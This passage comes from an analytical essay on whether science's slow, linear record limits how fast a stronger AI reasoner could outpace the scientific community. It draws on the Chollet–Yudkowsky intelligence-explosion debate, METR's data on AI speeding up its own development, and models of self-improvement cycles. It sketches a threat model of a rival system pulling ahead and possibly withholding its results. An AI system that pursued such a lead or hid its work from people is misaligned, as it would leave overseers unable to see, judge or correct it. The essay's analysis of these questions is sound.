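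This argument credits the system with work that it did alongside an expert. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the research for weeks, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof without him. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is the best witness to this, but he also works for the company that sells Claude, and the company was about to go public when he finished. The kernel confirms the theorem, but it can't verify his account of who did what.

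It is also uncertain how long the community would have needed on its own. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had meant to wait another year, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Months of expert reading had not brought these problems to public notice. If Masullo can repair the draft, one person was at most a year or so behind the AI system, and the Riemann hypothesis would look like another multiple discovery. If he can't, the draft will resemble the many earlier failed attempts.

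Evidence from outside mathematics is less favorable to AI systems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies from July in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are a very small sample, and the models were older than those that produced the autumn's proofs.

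The contrast still has a plausible explanation. An AI system that writes a formal proof can have each attempt checked immediately and reliably, so it can quickly discard thousands of failures and keep the attempt that works. Machine-learning research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Somebody has to judge whether an experiment answers the question and whether the question was worth asking, and an agent that judges these badly will not find out by running more code. Most of science resembles machine learning in this respect.

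## What the record implies for a contest with a stronger reasoner

People disagree about whether science's slow record sets a limit for every reasoner or only for human beings. Chollet and Yudkowsky took opposite sides on this in 2017 when they argued about the "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one and human intelligence would fall far behind. Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reposts the opening of Chollet's essay, which cites a 2015 survey in which 29% of the AI researchers who answered thought such an explosion likely or highly likely.

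### Chollet's case that a better mind would change little

Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No intelligence is general. A mind can solve the problems that its body, surroundings and culture have fitted it for.
2. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people.
3. The surroundings of brains therefore hold back problem-solving more than the brains do.
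4. Civilisation, and science in particular, already uses its own results to improve itself, yet it advances at a steady, linear pace.
5. So a better mind would join this system as one more part, and progress would continue much as before.

To show that no intelligence is general, Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world presents only a small and orderly selection of those problems. (MIRI is the research institute he co-founded.) He gives the example of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession suits almost any coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of

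(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

which is 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. But if a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the tosses are heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. Intelligence can therefore be more or less general even if nothing is completely general.

A contest with science depends more on how far a reasoner's skill in one field carries over to others. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI systems solved famous mathematical problems, but agents failed at open-ended machine-learning research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

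Chollet is more convincing when he says that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation, but he goes too far when he suggests that a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip. The entrepreneur Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, asks why so few of the people with access to the same knowledge achieve anything notable, and concludes that civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member. Neither view fits the record. The death of a star scientist lowers co-authors' output permanently, which would be unlikely if scientists were as interchangeable as transistors. Mendel's ratios were neglected for 34 years, which would not have happened if the fastest member set the pace.

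Chollet's evidence that brains are not the bottleneck comes mostly from very intelligent people. He sees no sign that scientists with an IQ of 170 achieve more than those with 130, and mentions that Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. But the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children for decades, found that even among the top 1% in mathematics, those with higher scores went on to publish more papers and earn more patents. Yudkowsky's objection is more basic. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so differences among people can't show what such a brain could do. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't build one.

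A direct test would add better thinking to a field and change nothing else. The closest example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

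This is only moderate evidence against Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. METR puts the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

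### Why linear progress wouldn't settle the matter

In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet explained why he expects scientific progress to be linear. As a field advances, researchers have more to learn, spend more time keeping up with each other, and need more expensive equipment. He calls this "exponential friction" and compares it to the air resistance that stops an engine from accelerating forever. He describes science as a very good model of a self-improving AI, but presents this as an intuition and not a proof.

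In the same interview he suggests that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress steady. If spending falls, easier discoveries remain, and someone soon makes them. This weakens his case, because linear progress would then partly reflect how much people choose to spend. A rival that spent far more would not be limited to the same pace.

Others deny that progress is linear. Crivello points to world output per person, which has risen exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives individuals great influence, but thinks science has been accelerating because it keeps producing better tools for research. As with Bloom's estimates, the answer depends heavily on how progress is measured, and output per person is a poor measure of scientific understanding.

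Even if Chollet is right about the past, his conclusion doesn't follow. Linear progress can be fast or slow, and a rival that advanced steadily at ten times the pace of science would get further ahead every year.

*The Singularity is not coming* also models an AI that improves itself. Each discovery speeds up the next but is worth only a fixed fraction of the one before, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling and its progress slows toward zero. This result depends on the fixed fraction, which Chollet's own simulation of a field doesn't support. In the simulation, the total grows roughly with the square root of the effort. If the AI's knowledge grew with the square root of the number of its discoveries, the *n*th discovery would add about 1/√*n* as much as the first and take about 1/√*n* as long. The AI would then make steady progress on fixed hardware until discoveries ran out.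 Chollet also acknowledged that an AI could progress faster than linearly if its computing resources grew fast enough.

### Yudkowsky's case that one system could pull ahead

Yudkowsky broadly accepts that physics, mathematics and medicine have not sped up recently. He argues that human brains and institutions caused this, that a single system need not share their weaknesses, and that a better system can overtake a large collective effort. If he is right, we can learn little from the record of science about how fast a stronger reasoner could go.

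He gives little evidence that institutions are to blame. He attributes the steady pace to "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and says that a full defence would take much longer. The delays in accepting new ideas partly support him, since hardly any of the 34 years before Mendel's work was accepted went on gathering evidence. But research productivity in chips fell 18-fold among companies that competed hard and so had strong reason to be efficient.

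AI research may be running into the same difficulty. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how this affects self-improvement. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, and *A* is their efficiency. The idea-production equation then becomes

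d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

so growth speeds up only if *λ* is larger than *β*. With a *λ* of 0.75 and the *β* of 2.4 that fits the whole economy, each gain would come more slowly than the last. Forethought argued in 2025 that AI software may be on the other side of the line. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If AI systems that did research with hardly any human involvement met the same falling returns as people do, Yudkowsky's explanation would be wrong, because the difficulty would lie in the problems themselves.

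His claim that a single system need not share human weaknesses is stronger. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, while a trained AI system can be copied in moments. But a stronger reasoner may not act as one mind. The Navier–Stokes result came from about 10,000 agents, and like scientists, such agents have to share their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. If they are copies of one model, they will probably share its mistakes. Scientists differ in what they find convincing, which is why du Toit defended continental drift when many other geologists rejected it.

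The evidence that one system can overtake a collective comes from games. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing only against itself. Within three days it was strong enough to beat an earlier version, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. People had been accumulating knowledge of Go for well over two thousand years. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. Go needs no laboratory, and its rules determine who won, so it shows what can happen in a field where no step requires waiting. The mathematics of 2026 suggests the same.

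Yudkowsky also mentions Garry Kasparov's 1999 win, as world chess champion, over thousands of people who discussed their moves online and voted on them. In a similar example from Crivello, 1.2 million people sharing the controls of one Pokémon game took 394 hours to finish what a child can do in about 25. But collectives do best when people can work on separate parts of a problem, and both crowds had to agree on a single sequence of moves. Kasparov's opponents also held out for 62 moves, which few of them could have done alone.

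Yudkowsky expects faster thinking to speed up research, but less than proportionally. He guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, and that computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up by at most a factor of 5. If the gain from computers were close to 5, Amdahl's law implies that researchers spend about 80% of their time waiting for computers, so faster thinking could speed up the work by only about 25%. Yudkowsky reconciles this limit with his 50-fold guess by assuming that faster researchers would switch to smaller experiments. His estimate therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which varies between fields.

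### Waiting steps that both sides face

A third view is that a stronger reasoner and the scientific community have to wait for the same experiments. If experiments limit the speed of most research, the reasoner gains little from thinking faster, and its lead stays small.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related point about self-improvement. It calls the time a system needs to complete one cycle of its feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, the system's ability can't become infinite by any finite date, however large the gains per generation are. Growth can still be very fast, since a system that doubled its ability every year would be about a thousand times as capable after ten years.

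Data could also limit the speed of progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI companies can generate their own training data where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. In other fields, their models may have to learn from the real world, where data can be collected only as fast as events happen.

The Covid vaccine trials support this view for medicine, but mathematics requires almost no waiting. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics because persistence alone turns up many easy gains. If so, a rival could improve itself quickly even while it waited for results in biology. The view that the trials support also assumes that both sides need the same number of experiments. It would fail if a reasoner regularly reached the same conclusions from a tenth as many,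 as AlphaFold already does for many protein structures.

METR's data show that an organisation may gain much less from AI than the people in it do. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's progress roughly doubled. If both figures are accurate, they imply that AI had sped up about 55% of the work. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the share could be quite different.

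### What the community would need in order to compete

To compete with a stronger reasoner, the scientific community would have to understand its results, agree on a response, and carry it out before those results were out of date.

Science could use some of a stronger reasoner's results without understanding them. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who would not see why it cools a house because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. But that person could still switch on the finished machine and feel the cold. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a remark by the Oxford mathematician James Maynard that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Researchers can use the theorem at once, but they will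 find it hard to improve the method until they know why it works.

They also have to see the results first, and a rival would have no duty to publish anything. The METR report is a mild example of this problem, since the models behind the latest gains were unreleased and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't read.

### How many cycles fit into one response

Suppose the rival completes a research cycle in six weeks, about as long as Alpöge and Claude needed for the Riemann proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Each cycle builds on the one before. The rival publishes everything, but the community can't respond to a result until most of the relevant field accepts it. The response times below come from earlier cases. The last column adds a one-year wait to every cycle, making each one 58 weeks long.

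| Time until the community responds | Similar case | Rival's completed cycles | With a one-year wait in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | High-temperature superconductors | 4 | 0 |
| 2 years | Continental drift, after the ship surveys | 17 | 1 |
| 5 years | Geology's change of mind in the 1960s | 43 | 4 |
| 12 years | Ulcers | 104 | 10 |

The waiting step cuts the rival's lead by a factor of almost ten. If the community took six months to respond, it would be ready before the rival finished its next cycle.

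But the community has to wait for its own experiments too. Suppose it needs five years per cycle for everything else. Without waiting, the rival is 43 times as fast. With a one-year wait on both sides, the community takes six years per cycle and the rival 58 weeks, so the rival is 5.4 times as fast. With a ten-year wait, the rival is only 1.5 times as fast. In all three cases, though, the community falls almost five more years behind with each cycle, because the wait adds the same time to both sides and doesn't shorten the time the community spends on acceptance. After three cycles, it is nearly 15 years behind.

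The example may exaggerate the rival's lead in two ways. First, later cycles may add less than earlier ones. If total progress grows with the square root of the number of cycles, as in Chollet's simulation, 43 cycles produce about 6.6 times as much progress as one cycle, and 4 cycles produce twice as much. Second, the community doesn't have to wait for a majority to accept a result. A few laboratories can start work on it while everyone else doubts it, as Kitcher's well-run community would arrange, so the community's speed depends on how quickly those laboratories respond. On the other hand, the rival could run thousands of projects during each year of waiting and build on the best.

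Agreeing on what to do about a problem can take longer than understanding it. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Two months later, METR's report described progress at Amodei's own company as about twice as fast as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error. It predicts that AI would help with some of the resulting problems, but that others would arrive before AI was capable enough, and that some agreements have to be in place beforehand.

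### Whether AI tools broaden science or narrow it

The scientific community could use AI systems itself, as many scientists already do. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million natural science papers, in which scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers engaged with each other's work 22% less. The article also cites a December 2025 *Science* study of more than two million preprints, in which scientists who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts.

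Neither study assigned the tools at random, and ambitious scientists may have adopted them first, so the measured gains in output are probably too high. The loss of breadth matters more here, because Kitcher's chemists did far better when they split between two approaches than when they all chose the better one. A tool that gave everyone the same good advice would push them towards a single approach. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly expects ideas to become more alike as researchers consult the same few models. He thinks this is easy to miss because people can see their own productivity rise, while real progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

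How scientists use AI tools may matter as much as how many of them do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests. When they were looking for a research direction, they often asked the system to propose one, and Narayanan's worry applies most directly to those requests. In a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the scientists had enrolled in its plan for researchers, so the 98% is weak evidence of what scientists in general expect.

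### Whether checking keeps pace with output

Journals are finding it harder to check what they receive. The editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 to early 2026. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but they are worse written and editors reject many of them at the first screening. More than 30% of reviews show some use of AI, and those reviews are harder to read and pay less attention to data. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* adds that by January 2026 the readability of submissions was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier. This evidence comes from one journal, and the editors relied on software to detect AI writing, but they consider the strain unsustainable.

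More papers could also make the average finding less reliable. Suppose researchers use the time they save to test less promising ideas, so that 2% of their hypotheses are true instead of 10%. At 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, the share of positive findings that are true falls from 64% to about 25%. The community would then have more papers to check and more errors to find. Chollet predicted in May 2024 that using language models to generate a hundred times more weak papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison 2024).

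Polished writing can hide weak reasoning, which makes checking harder still. Bresnahan (2026) shares this worry in *LLMs and the work of science* and notes that some overwhelmed reviewers are turning to AI for help. He also points out that we can't tell much about a study's quality just from whether it used AI, and that counting papers was a bad way to judge scientists long before these tools existed.

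AI systems can both write and check papers, but they can't yet check them dependably. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, July 2026) describes their weaknesses as reviewers. In the autumn of 2026 an anonymous author had two AI agents repeat analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman and a third check the results, and the agents reported a number of problems. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, objects that the author released no data or code, so nobody could check the audit. An audit like this only adds to the community's work.

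### How quickly the community can move when it has to

Emergencies have greatly shortened the time from medical research to practice. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a large trial of possible Covid-19 treatments in ordinary hospitals. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and the British health service adopted it the same day. The Covid vaccines took less than a year to develop. In both cases, researchers ran steps in parallel, regulators looked at data as they came in, and governments paid for work that might fail. These measures cut the time spent on coordination, which makes up much of the usual 17 years, without requiring a new kind of mind.

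Governments can also act before a field has settled a question. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, while aircraft measurements were still confirming the cause, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals most researchers suspected of causing it. In those 28 months, the rival in the example above would have finished 20 six-week cycles, or two if each also included a one-year wait.

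Working quickly also led to errors. In March 2020 the US regulator allowed hospitals to give Covid patients the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, with little evidence that it worked. It withdrew permission in June, after trials found no benefit. That mistake lasted 11 weeks, while the mistaken use of lidocaine after heart attacks lasted 25 years. A community that accepts ideas quickly can tolerate more mistakes if it also tests those ideas quickly.

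Emergencies may be a poor guide to a contest with a stronger reasoner, because people could see the disease and agreed it was an enemy. A rival's lead might be hard to see, and many people would profit from it. Emergency measures also draw people away from other work, so a community can't apply them to everything at once.

Formal checking doesn't have this drawback, and in mathematics it has already cut one stage from years to a day. It can't certify an experiment, but software can rerun the calculations in an empirical paper. Judging by SCORE's attempts to repeat published analyses, these reruns would catch many mistakes before anyone built on them. The obstacle is access to the data, which SCORE's researchers usually couldn't get. Journals could change that by refusing to publish papers without their data and code.
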